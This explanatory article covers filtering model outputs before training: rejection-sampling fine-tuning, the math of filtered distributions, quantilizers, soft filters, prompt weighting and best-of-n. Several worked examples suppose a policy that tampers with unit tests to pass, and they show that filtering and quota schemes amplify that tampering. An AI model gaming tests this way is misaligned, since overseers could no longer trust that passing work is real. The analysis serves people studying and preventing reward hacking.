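# Filtering Model Outputs Before Training: What Discarding the Worst Samples Does to a Language Model

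## What does it mean to filter outputs before the training loss?

Filtering outputs before training means sampling responses from a model, discarding those that fail some test, and training on the rest. This is a routine step in making language models, and often the model being trained is the one that wrote the responses. Developers use filtering to teach mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. They also use it to remove text they do not want a model to imitate, such as a response that repeats one sentence for several pages.

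Filtering discards responses before they enter the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. A discarded response therefore has no direct effect on the model. The main alternative is to keep bad responses in the training batch with a low score, so that training makes them less likely.

### Basic terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a full response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. When researchers treat the model in training as a probability distribution over responses, they call it a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. A *rollout*, or sample, is one complete response drawn from the policy. For an agent, which runs code or calls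 tools over many turns, the rollout is the whole run.

A *reward* is a number that scores a rollout. Some rewards come from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Others come from a *verifier*, an automatic check such as unit tests or a comparison with a stored answer. What counts as correct depends on the verifier. As *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out, rule-based verifiers can reject answers that are equivalent to the stored one, and superficial cues can sway a model acting as a judge. The *filter* is the rule for keeping or discarding a rollout based on its reward and any other checks. Its acceptance rate, Z, is the probability that a rollout from the current policy passes.

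For the surviving rollouts developers mostly use the ordinary *next-token loss*:

L = −Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response, and it is small when the policy already gave each of them a high probability. The prompt's tokens are usually left out, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training (all training after the initial training on a large body of text). A *gradient update* then changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the kept responses more probable. Because probabilities sum to one, the other responses together become less probable, but the loss has no term that specifically targets the discarded ones.

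Two quantities help to describe what training has done to a policy. *Entropy* measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

H(P) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln (P(y) / Q(y))

Entropy and divergence are both measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy can answer only "yes" or "no". Before training it gives each answer half the time (call this Q), and after training it says "yes" nine times in ten (call this P). Entropy has fallen from 0.69 nats to 0.33. The divergence D(P‖Q) is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, while D(Q‖P) is about 0.51. The order matters most when an outcome disappears. If the trained policy never says "no", D(P‖Q) is only 0.69 nats, while D(Q‖P) is infinite.

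### One round on a single prompt

*Rejection-sampling fine-tuning* is the simplest way to train on filtered outputs. For example, one round might start with the prompt "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20?", whose stored answer is 210.

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes eight responses. Three use the formula 20 × 21 / 2 and get 210. One adds the numbers one at a time, makes two slips that happen to cancel, and also gets 210. Two compute 20 × 20 / 2 and answer 200, one leaves out the last number and answers 190, and one wanders until it hits the length limit.
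2. **Score.** The verifier extracts the final number from each response and compares it with 210. Four responses get a 1 and four get a 0.
3. **Discard.** The four failures leave the data. The observed acceptance rate is 4 in 8, a rough estimate of Z for this prompt.
4. **Train.** The developers run gradient updates on the four survivors with the next-token loss, usually together with survivors from thousands of other prompts.
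5. **Repeat.** The updated policy writes eight new responses, of which perhaps five now pass, and the cycle starts again.

The response whose errors cancel out gets the same weight in training as the responses with sound reasoning, because the verifier checked only the final number. If all eight responses to a prompt fail, that prompt contributes no training examples.

A reward model, unlike a verifier, gives no natural line between pass and fail, so developers have to choose one. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter on the method, compares two selection rules using scores for five prompts with four responses each. Keeping the best response per prompt leaves every prompt with one training example. Keeping the five best responses overall leaves one prompt with two examples and another with none, because the best response to that prompt scored only 0.6. The overall rule selects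 higher-scoring responses but favours easy prompts. Lambert suggests generating 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt at a sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, of 0.7 to 1.0, because a filter has little to choose from when the responses are few or nearly alike. The chapter also proposes training a second copy of the model on randomly chosen responses from the same pool as a control. If the copy trained on high-scoring responses does no better than the control, the scores or the samples carried no useful signal.

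### The statistical method behind the name

In statistics, rejection sampling (also called the accept-reject method) is a way to draw from a distribution p that is hard to sample, using a distribution q that is easy to sample. The statistician finds a constant M large enough that p(y) ≤ M q(y) for every outcome y, then draws a proposal y from q and accepts it with probability p(y) / (M q(y)). If the proposal is rejected, the statistician draws another. The accepted draws follow p exactly, and each one takes M proposals on average.

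Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and the proposal is a fair coin. The largest ratio of target to proposal is 0.8 / 0.5, so M = 1.6. Every head passes, and a tail passes with probability 0.2 / (1.6 × 0.5), which is one in four. Out of 1,000 tosses, about 500 heads and 125 tails remain, so 80% of the remaining tosses are heads.

Language-model developers use the terms of rejection sampling but little of its math. In Lambert's account, the current model is the proposal, the reward model is the filter, and the target is "high-quality completions", a distribution for which nobody has a formula. Filtering by a fixed pass mark is still a special case of the classical method. The acceptance probability is one for a pass and zero for a fail, and the target is the model's own distribution restricted to passing responses. Keeping only the top-scoring response does not fit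 the classical method, because whether a response is kept depends on the others in its batch. In classical rejection sampling, the accepted samples are the final result, whereas developers train a network on them, and the network may reproduce their distribution only roughly. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the highest-scoring one to the user, without any training.

### History

The loop of generating, selecting and imitating predates its use in chatbots. In 2017 Anthony, Tian and Barber described expert iteration and tried it on the board game Hex. A tree search guided by a neural network finds better moves than the network would pick alone, the network trains to imitate those moves, and the improved network guides the next search. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar loop to written reasoning with STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. STaR trains the model on its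 explanations that end in the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer and prompts it for an explanation that leads to that answer.

Work on human preferences also led to this method. Lambert lists OpenAI's WebGPT of 2021, Anthropic's early helpful-and-harmless assistant and Meta's Llama 2 chat models among the projects that used rejection sampling, and credits RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), published by Dong and colleagues in 2023, with formalising it. ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the same year, samples a large batch of outputs and then fine-tunes on it several times with a rising reward threshold. For Llama 2, also from 2023, Meta's researchers sampled several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward, and then applied reinforcement learning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) traces the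 name rejection-sampling fine-tuning, for the version with a verifier, to Yuan and colleagues in 2023.

### Where a filter can sit

The example of the sum from 1 to 20 describes an offline filter, where developers generate a dataset, clean it, and train on the fixed result. Other filters remove whole prompts. For *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026), developers sampled at least four responses to each prompt from the current checkpoint and kept the prompt only if at least two responses were right and at least two were wrong. Some algorithms filter prompts without an explicit rule. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the responses are right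 or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt produces no learning signal. For this reason, *Is it RL or Data?* describes GRPO's objective as a data filter.

A filter can also drop individual rollouts during a reinforcement learning run. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) compares methods, one of which removes the rollouts with the lowest advantage. It drops one rollout from each group of four with probability 0.2 or 0.4, which removes 5% or 10% of rollouts overall. The method computes advantages before the removal and does not recompute them afterwards.

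Many rollout filters discard samples for reasons unrelated to quality. *GLM-5* (2026), an open model built for programming and agent work, generated rollouts on some machines while other machines updated its parameters. The policy may therefore be updated several times during a long agent run. The developers discarded runs whose oldest policy version was too many updates behind, and excluded runs that failed because the software environment had crashed. If more than half of a group of runs was still valid, they filled the gaps with copies of valid runs; otherwise they dropped the group.

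A filter can also arise by accident. A cluster that interrupts unfinished responses and later regenerates them from scratch will favour short ones, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls this mathematically incorrect and avoids it by saving every token as the model produces it, so that an interrupted response can resume where it stopped. The staleness rule in *GLM-5* presumably also favours short responses, since long runs are the most likely to go stale, but *GLM-5* accepts this for the sake of stable training.

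The most fine-grained filters work on individual steps within a rollout. *GLM-5* keeps erroneous segments in its fine-tuning data but masks them out of the loss. The model is trained on the correction that follows, with the mistake as context, but is not trained to make the mistake.

### What current pipelines filter for

Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 document some of the details, including filtering rules based on much more than whether an answer is correct.

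Correctness is still the most common requirement. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on agents for weather reporting, gives an unusually complete set of rules. A rollout qualifies if its answer earns full credit, the agent called the required tool, the infrastructure did not fail, and the output follows the prescribed format. A rollout still qualifies if the agent breaks its own code and then repairs it. The developers kept at most two rollouts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Of their two models, the 4-billion-parameter one earned full credit with the required tool call in 31.7% of rollouts, and the 27-billion-parameter one did so in 55.0%. These figures are upper limits on the acceptance rates, because rollouts also had to meet the other conditions.

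The Qwen team at Alibaba screened for the quality of the reasoning as well. To prepare the first reasoning data for the models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), they removed responses on six grounds:

- a wrong final answer
- substantial repetition
- evident guesswork
- a mismatch between the reasoning and the summary
- inappropriate mixing of languages or shifts of style
- suspicious similarity to items in the validation set

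The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also discarded off-topic or potentially harmful exchanges for its vision-language models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, dropped heavily repetitive responses even when the answer was correct. It also dropped any response in which Chinese characters made up 5% or more of the text, because the model was meant to reason in English.

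Developers disagree about whether to prefer short or long responses. The *Zephyrus-R1* tie-break favours short ones, while NVIDIA discarded all samples under 5,000 tokens when preparing reasoning data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), to concentrate on fully developed, multi-step reasoning. A model trained on data filtered by length learns a style as well as a skill.

The filtered outputs can also come from other models. NVIDIA took most of the reasoning examples in the Nemotron data from stronger models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Filtering a teacher's outputs can add solutions that the student would never have sampled, which filtering the student's own outputs cannot do. Some pipelines combine filtering a model's own outputs with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, first improved a policy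 by reinforcement learning, then sampled four candidate solutions per question from it and filtered them down to about a million examples. It went back to the earlier pre-trained checkpoint, trained it on these examples, and used the result as the starting point for another stage of reinforcement learning. The paper credits this pattern to DeepSeek's 2025 work.

AI systems that build training sets use much the same filters. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI research agents try to improve other models, the agents kept successful runs, set length limits, and removed duplicate prompts and runs stuck in loops.

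Two experiments measured the effect of the filter itself. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6 on agent runs from 1,181 queries, with and without rejection sampling. The original model averaged 0.405 over five benchmarks. Training on unfiltered runs cut the average to 0.205, and the score on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, fell from 0.608 to 0.090. Training on filtered runs gave an average of 0.421. The filter clearly prevented damage, but the evidence of improvement is weaker than the average suggests, because one benchmark, SciCode-MP, rose from 0.062 to 0.169, and without it the filtered model would average slightly below the original.

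Unfiltered training did no such harm in *3DCodeFactory* (2026), a study of agents that write code for 3D scenes. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 53.02 on the BlenderWorld benchmark before training, 63.86 after training on unfiltered runs, and 70.13 after training on filtered ones, so well over half of the gain came without any filter. Averaged over three benchmarks, filtering added 7.11 points for a weaker 9-billion-parameter model and 3.12 for the larger one. People who checked the filter's decisions blind found that about one in eight rejected runs was sound and that about one in eleven defective runs got through.

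*K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, was trained mostly without a correctness filter. Through the middle stages of training and the fine-tuning that followed, the developers used nearly all their agent runs, right or wrong, and they replayed the correct ones in the final phase. They think that unverified runs still teach useful habits such as exploring a code repository, planning and recovering from errors. But every run had to pass strict automatic checks of format and behaviour, and some datasets included only successes. For web-browsing tasks, for example, the developers kept only the runs that the agent itself judged successful. Elsewhere they labelled failures instead of deleting them. One set of long-document questions has 47,653 verified conversations and a separate tier of 145,000 that failed verification.

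A pipeline can also use both filters and penalties. NVIDIA discarded malformed actions from the tool-use examples for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, but kept malformed responses in the batch when it trained a specialist video model with reinforcement learning. If a response there lacked exactly one properly marked block of reasoning, NVIDIA set its task reward to zero and fixed its advantage at −5, so that the update would make the response less likely even when its answer was right.

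## What distribution is left when the worst samples are removed?

A model trained on filtered samples learns to imitate the distribution of the samples that pass the filter. When the filter has a fixed pass mark, this distribution has a short formula, which developers can use to predict much of the filter's effect before training.

### The filtered distribution

Take a single prompt x, and let f(y) equal 1 if response y passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The acceptance rate is Z = Σ π(y | x) f(y), and the survivors follow the distribution

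p(y | x) = π(y | x) f(y) / Z

The distribution p is the policy conditioned on passing. Failing responses get probability zero, and dividing by Z scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The factor 1/Z is the constant M of classical rejection sampling. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) calls p the "gold" model for text that must always satisfy some constraint. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) proposes p as the ideal target for training with a verifier.

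Every surviving response becomes 1/Z times as likely, where Z is the probability that a sample passes the filter, so the ratios between the survivors' probabilities do not change. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as that they were first cultivated in Africa. If both sentences pass the filter, the ratio is still 100 to 1, so filtering preserves what the model knows about potatoes but does not correct the false sentence.

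The filtered distribution p gives each response it keeps 1/Z times its probability under the original policy π, where Z is the fraction of rollouts kept. The KL divergence D(p‖π) is the average logarithm of that ratio under p, so it equals ln(1/Z). A filter that discards half of all rollouts moves p 0.69 nats from the policy, and one that discards 99% moves it 4.6 nats. The reverse divergence, D(π‖p), is infinite whenever the filter discards anything.

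Many other distributions also pass every time. A model that repeated one correct answer forever would do so. Among all of them, p is the closest to the original policy. To see this, let s be any distribution that never fails. Then

D(s‖π) = D(s‖p) + ln(1/Z)

The divergence D(s‖p) is zero when s equals p and positive otherwise, so any other choice lies further from π.

The same formula applies to a whole category of responses, such as those that use a particular method. The category's new share is its old share multiplied by its pass rate and divided by Z. It becomes more common if its pass rate is above the average, Z, and rarer if it is below. Since no pass rate exceeds one, filtering can multiply a category's share by at most 1/Z.

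### A worked example

Suppose a policy responds to a programming task in four ways, one of which is to tamper with the unit tests so that they pass. The filter keeps every rollout that passes the tests. Three of the four ways pass, with probabilities 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, so the acceptance rate is 0.40. Each of the three, including tampering, is therefore 1/0.40 = 2.5 times as likely in the filtered distribution.

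| Type of rollout | Before | Passes? | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ordinary method | 30% | Yes | 75% |
| Correct, rare method | 5% | Yes | 12.5% |
| Wrong | 60% | No | 0% |
| Tampers with the tests | 5% | Yes | 12.5% |

The ordinary method is six times as common as the rare one both before and after filtering. The target is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats, from the original policy. If each row is treated as a single response, a policy that always used the ordinary method would be 1.20 nats away.

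Tampering also grew 2.5 times, from 5% of rollouts to 12.5%, which is the most that this acceptance rate allows. If the developers add a check that catches half of the tampering, Z falls to 0.375 and tampering still rises to 6.7%, because tampering rollouts pass 50% of the time and the average rollout passes only 37.5% of the time. The check has to catch about 63% of the tampering before training on the remaining rollouts makes tampering rarer.

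### Quantilizers

A limit similar to 1/Z appears in research on safe decision-making. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility. If the utility function leaves out something important, the highest-scoring action may be disastrous. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A filter that keeps the best 10% of a policy's rollouts produces a 0.1-quantilizer whose base distribution is the policy.

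Taylor proved that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times the expected cost of relying on the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. The cost can be anything the utility function leaves out, as long as it is never negative. The bound holds because, as noted above, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Quantilizing also gets the highest expected utility of any strategy that guarantees this bound for every possible cost. Such a strategy cannot give any action more than 1/q times its base probability, so it gets the most utility by raising the best actions to that cap and dropping the rest.

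The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a heap of apples with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. One proposal, in the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, is to train a generative model on human actions and prompt it to describe how a good person would do the task. The post notes that the model might instead imitate someone who only thinks they are good. Another post, *when to use quantilization*, explains that this approach assumes a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures in a reward function but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

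When a model trains on its own outputs, the base distribution is whatever the current policy produces. In the worked example, the policy already tampers in one rollout out of 20, and the tests do not catch it. The assumption rules out this kind of frequent, unmentioned failure. The guarantee still holds, but it only limits tampering to at most 12.5%. With a stricter filter, it may set no limit at all. If a behaviour appears in 1% of rollouts and the filter keeps only the top 1%, every rollout it keeps could show that behaviour.

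A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that the guarantee no longer holds if the hidden harm has no upper limit. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and when decisions repeat. A filter that scores an agent's whole runs and keeps half of them can at most double the probability of any run. If the filter is instead applied to each of ten successive steps, keeping the better half every time, some runs can become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Harm that depends on a particular combination of steps could grow by the same factor.

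Choosing q, the fraction of samples to keep, is a separate problem. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Stricter filtering also has diminishing returns. By the measure in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the optimisation gained grows with the logarithm of 1/q, while the number of samples needed grows with 1/q.

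### Fixed and relative pass marks

If the pass mark stays fixed and the model fits the filtered distribution perfectly, then after the first round, further rounds of sampling, filtering and training change nothing. The new policy produces only responses that pass, so the filter removes nothing. The policy therefore stays at p, and no behaviour exceeds 1/Z times its original probability.

A rule that drops the worst 10% in each round does not converge like this, because there is always a worst 10%. Each round multiplies the limit on how much more common a behaviour can become by 1/0.9. After 20 rounds with a perfect fit, the policy is the original one restricted to its best 12%, and a behaviour can be about 8.2 times as common as it was at the start. After 44 rounds the limit is above 100 times. Each round moves the policy by only 0.105 nats, but the total after 20 rounds is 2.1 nats.

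In the programming example, dropping the worst 10% would eliminate the last wrong answers in the ninth round. The remaining rollouts all pass the tests and have the same score, so any further change depends on how the developers break ties. If they drop tied rollouts at random, the policy stops changing. If they prefer short ones, as some of the pipelines described earlier do, the policy keeps moving towards short responses. A reward threshold that rises, like the one in ReST, has a similar effect to a relative threshold until it stops rising.

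*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a softer kind of relative selection. Its motivating example is an image generator that offers a user several pictures, and the one the user picks may end up in a later model's training data. In each round the current model produces K samples and one is kept, chosen with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. No output can become K times as likely in one round, so a small K keeps the changes small. When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales the total to one, so t rounds multiply it by exp(tr) before rescaling.

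If the loop runs indefinitely, the model converges to its initial distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, provided it initially gave those outputs some probability. All other outputs disappear, even those that are nearly as good. Ferbach and colleagues also studied loops that mix reference data into every round. If half of each round's data comes from the original model, for instance, a perfectly fitted model gives every output at least half its original probability.

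### Soft filters

A filter can also accept responses with a probability that rises with their reward:

A(y) = exp((r(y) − r_max) / β)

Here r_max is the highest possible reward, and β controls how strict the filter is. A response with the top reward always passes. One whose reward is lower by β passes 37% of the time, and one whose reward is lower by 2β passes 14% of the time. The survivors follow

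p_β(y | x) = π(y | x) exp(r(y) / β) / W

where W is the average of exp(r/β) over the policy's own responses.

This distribution is also the exact solution to a standard problem in reinforcement learning. Developers who train on human preferences usually want a high reward without moving too far from the original model, so they look for the distribution s that maximises

J(s) = (average reward under s) − β D(s‖π)

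Substituting the formula for p_β turns this into J(s) = β ln W − β D(s‖p_β). The first term does not depend on s, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when s equals p_β. Accepting samples with probability A(y) therefore draws from the distribution that maximises the KL-regularised reward, without any reinforcement learning. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, state this as a lemma and call it a folklore result. It is useful for their diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many steps, because the KL term for such models is intractable. In the limit of large K, t rounds of the selection loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied are equivalent to choosing β = 1/t.

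In the programming example, let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With β = 1, the filter accepts 37% of the wrong answers, which make up 36% of the survivors, down from 60% of the original samples. With β = 0.25, they make up 2.7% of the survivors. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that, for any reward that is either 0 or 1, p_β approaches the hard filter's distribution as β approaches zero. A hard filter on correctness therefore has the same target as reinforcement learning with a vanishingly small KL penalty, although the two methods may approach it differently.

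When rewards are graded, the exact method can require generating many responses for each one it keeps. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the filter accepts about one response in ten at β = 0.1 and one in a hundred at β = 0.01. Developers also need to know r_max, which a reward model does not provide. If they set it too low, the formula gives some of the best responses an acceptance probability above one, which is impossible, so the filter under-represents them. Anil and colleagues say that, for efficiency, practitioners use methods that always accept a fixed share of the samples, such as best-of-n.

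Those methods also optimise a KL-regularised reward, but it differs from the one the developers wrote down. Anil and colleagues unify the methods in a framework called GRAFT (Generalized Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning). Under any of these rules, the survivors follow the original distribution multiplied by each response's average chance of acceptance. This distribution is optimal for a reshaped reward equal to β times the logarithm of that chance. For a hard filter, the reshaped reward is zero for a pass and minus infinity for a fail. Anil and colleagues also reshape the reward deliberately, to keep generated molecules varied. If a batch contains N copies of the same valid molecule, they keep exactly one, so each copy has a 1/N chance of acceptance. The reshaped reward is therefore higher for molecules that the model rarely produces.

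The same arithmetic applies to filters that nobody intended as rewards. Suppose crashes and time limits remove 20% of the short correct runs and 60% of the long ones. Short runs are kept twice as often as long ones, so their odds relative to long runs double in the target distribution, just as they would if the developers had rewarded brevity.

### The mix of prompts

Filtering also changes how much each prompt counts in training. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and the developers sample ten responses to each and discard the incorrect ones. On average, they keep nine responses to the easy problem and one to the hard problem. If they train on every response they keep, the easy problem gets nine times the weight of the hard one. The probability that they keep no responses to the hard problem is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

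*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this shift in part of MetaMathQA, a widely used dataset of filtered responses to problems from the MATH benchmark. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original training set. After filtering, 51.1% of the problems at that level had no new response, and the level supplied only 10.5% of all samples. The shift is smaller on easier benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, because models readily produce correct answers to most of those problems.

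The simplest fix is to average the loss over each prompt's survivors and then across prompts. In the example, each of the nine easy survivors then gets a ninth of the weight of the single hard survivor. Since the hard problem still has no survivors 35% of the time, the easy problem keeps an advantage of about 1.5 to 1 over many rounds.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) derives this averaging from statistics. It treats the model's reasoning as a hidden variable between the problem and its known answer. The filtered distribution is then the posterior, the distribution of the model's reasoning given that it reached the right answer. Filtering and retraining become the two steps of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. The goal is to raise the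 logarithm of each prompt's solve rate, so an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 45% to 90%. Yao and colleagues also vary the number of responses sampled per prompt according to the prompt's acceptance rate and how much its samples would change the parameters. In their experiments on mathematical problems, this made training converge two to four times as fast as sampling the same number for every prompt.

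Quotas fix how many correct responses each prompt contributes. Tong and colleagues tried two schemes. "Uniform" sampled until each problem had 40 correct responses, which takes about 44 attempts at a solve rate of 90% and 400 at 10%. "Prop2Diff" made the number of correct responses proportional to the problem's failure rate, with up to 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for every easy problem. Both schemes limited the number of attempts, after which the researchers kept whatever correct responses they had. Each scheme produced about 590,000 examples, and models trained on them did better on average across six mathematical benchmarks than models trained on an equally large set from ordinary rejection sampling.

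*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses less compute by giving every problem two attempts, those still unsolved ten more, and the remainder another 100. This greatly improves coverage. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 98% chance of having no correct response after two attempts, but only a 32% chance after all 112. However, the problems are weighted unevenly. On average, a problem with a 90% solve rate ends up with about 1.9 correct responses, one with a 10% solve rate with 3.8, and one with a 1% solve rate with 1.0.

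When the filter lets bad responses through, quotas increase their share of the surviving data by giving more weight to hard prompts, where a passing response is least likely to be honest. Suppose the policy solves an easy task honestly 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and tampers with the tests in 1% of rollouts on both. With equal sampling, about 2% of all survivors tampered, because few survivors come from the hard task. With equal quotas, about 26% did, because half of the hard task's survivors tampered.

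### Why the trained model differs from the target

The formulas describe the target distribution, but a real model misses it in several ways, beginning with the limited number of samples. In the programming example, the rare method makes up 12.5% of the target. If only four samples for a prompt survive filtering, there is a 59% chance that the rare method is missing from that prompt's training data. With 40 survivors, the chance falls to 0.5%. Kruszewski and colleagues show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises D(p‖π_θ), where π_θ is the model in training, but that it can overfit because it trains on a finite pool.

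The model also cannot fit p exactly. Fine-tuning never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every failing response remains possible. Generating text one token at a time makes an exact fit harder still. Kim and colleagues consider a filter that rejects any text containing the word "malaria". Under p, that word is impossible, and openings about mosquitoes are less likely because they often lead to it. The model therefore has to learn to account for the filter from its first words. Blocking the word only when it is about to appear would satisfy the filter but leave too many texts about mosquitoes. Kim and colleagues prove that in some cases no practical model that writes token by token can match p, assuming that P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists accept. In their construction, a perfect match would let the model quickly decide problems for which no fast method is thought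 to exist.

Kim and colleagues saw this gap in experiments with Gemma-2B, a small open model. The model wrote 30-token texts, and a filter kept those containing the string "amazing". About one text in 435 passed, so a budget of 800,000 samples yields about 1,800 training examples. Fine-tuning on these examples brought the model closer to the target at first and then stopped helping. The same happened in a story-writing task where about one sample in 200 passed. A method that sampled from the model as it improved, and reweighted those samples towards the original target, came closer in both tasks. Kim and colleagues kept the filter in use after training to discard the remaining failures before anyone saw them. In the "amazing" task, about 42% of the best-trained model's texts passed.

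When a model cannot fit p exactly, the loss determines which errors it makes. Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses, of which the filter rejects the second. The original policy gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, so the target is 0.5, 0 and 0.5. An alternative policy with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 produces responses that pass the filter 90% of the time, against 66% for the original, but its divergence D(p‖π_θ) is higher, at 0.57 nats against 0.42. The loss penalises a model more for neglecting a good response than for continuing to produce a bad one, so a model that fits poorly will tend to keep producing some responses that the filter rejects.

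An imperfect fit also means that a second round with a fixed pass mark still changes the model. If the model passes 80% of the time after the first round, the second round filters out the other 20% of its responses. But the second round's target is the new model restricted to passing responses, so any accidental shift from the first round carries over. For example, a correct method that happened to be missing from the first set of survivors is less likely to be sampled in the second round.

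The filter is applied only to responses to the training prompts. The filtered distribution is defined separately for each prompt, but all prompts share one set of parameters, so training on the surviving responses to one prompt changes the responses to others. On a new prompt, nothing in the loss keeps the model to the policy's original proportions, and the limit of 1/Z does not apply. The same is true of a training prompt for which every response failed. The model's behaviour on that prompt still changes, and how it changes depends on the prompts that did have surviving responses.

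## How does filtering compare with picking the best of n?

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a question and returns the highest-scoring one. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so every new question requires generating n responses. Developers can also train a model on the winning responses, as Meta did for Llama 2. Best-of-n then becomes a filter that keeps one response in n, and the trained model answers with a single response. How close that response comes to a best-of-n winner depends on the training.

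### The distribution of the winner

Best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank. Each score can therefore be replaced by its quantile F, the share of the policy's own responses to the same prompt that score lower. If scores never tie, the quantile of a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below some value u only if all n quantiles are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating uⁿ gives the density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the winner follows the distribution

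π⁽ⁿ⁾(y | x) = n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ π(y | x)

Picking the best of n = 4 responses makes the top response four times as likely, the median response half as likely, and a response at the tenth percentile 1/250 as likely.

The KL divergence from the policy is the average logarithm of the multiplier n Fⁿ⁻¹ among winners. The average of ln F among winners is −1/n, which gives

D(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.6 nats for n = 100. The selected response's average quantile is n/(n + 1), which is also its win rate against a fresh response from the policy.

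Best-of-n gets nearly the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence from the original model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the distribution with the highest win rate at each KL divergence. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats and wins 80% of comparisons with the original model, while their formula gives a maximum of 80.4% at that divergence.

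Like other selection rules, best-of-n maximises a transformed reward with a KL penalty, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) show in *BOND*. For scores without ties, the reward is ln F and the penalty weight β is 1/(n − 1). The logarithm is steepest near zero, so avoiding bad responses matters more to this reward than producing excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.69. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, best-of-n also approaches the optimum for the original reward when sequences are long and n grows exponentially with their length.

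### Ties and pass/fail scores

For several years, researchers treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. A language model has a finite set of possible responses, and the same one can turn up several times among the n samples. The exact probability that response y wins is

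π⁽ⁿ⁾(y | x) = F≤(y)ⁿ − F<(y)ⁿ

where F≤ is the probability that a random response scores no higher than y, and F< the probability that it scores strictly lower. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. However large n becomes, best-of-n can do no more than always return the better answer, which is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original policy. At n = 100 the usual formula gives 3.6 nats.

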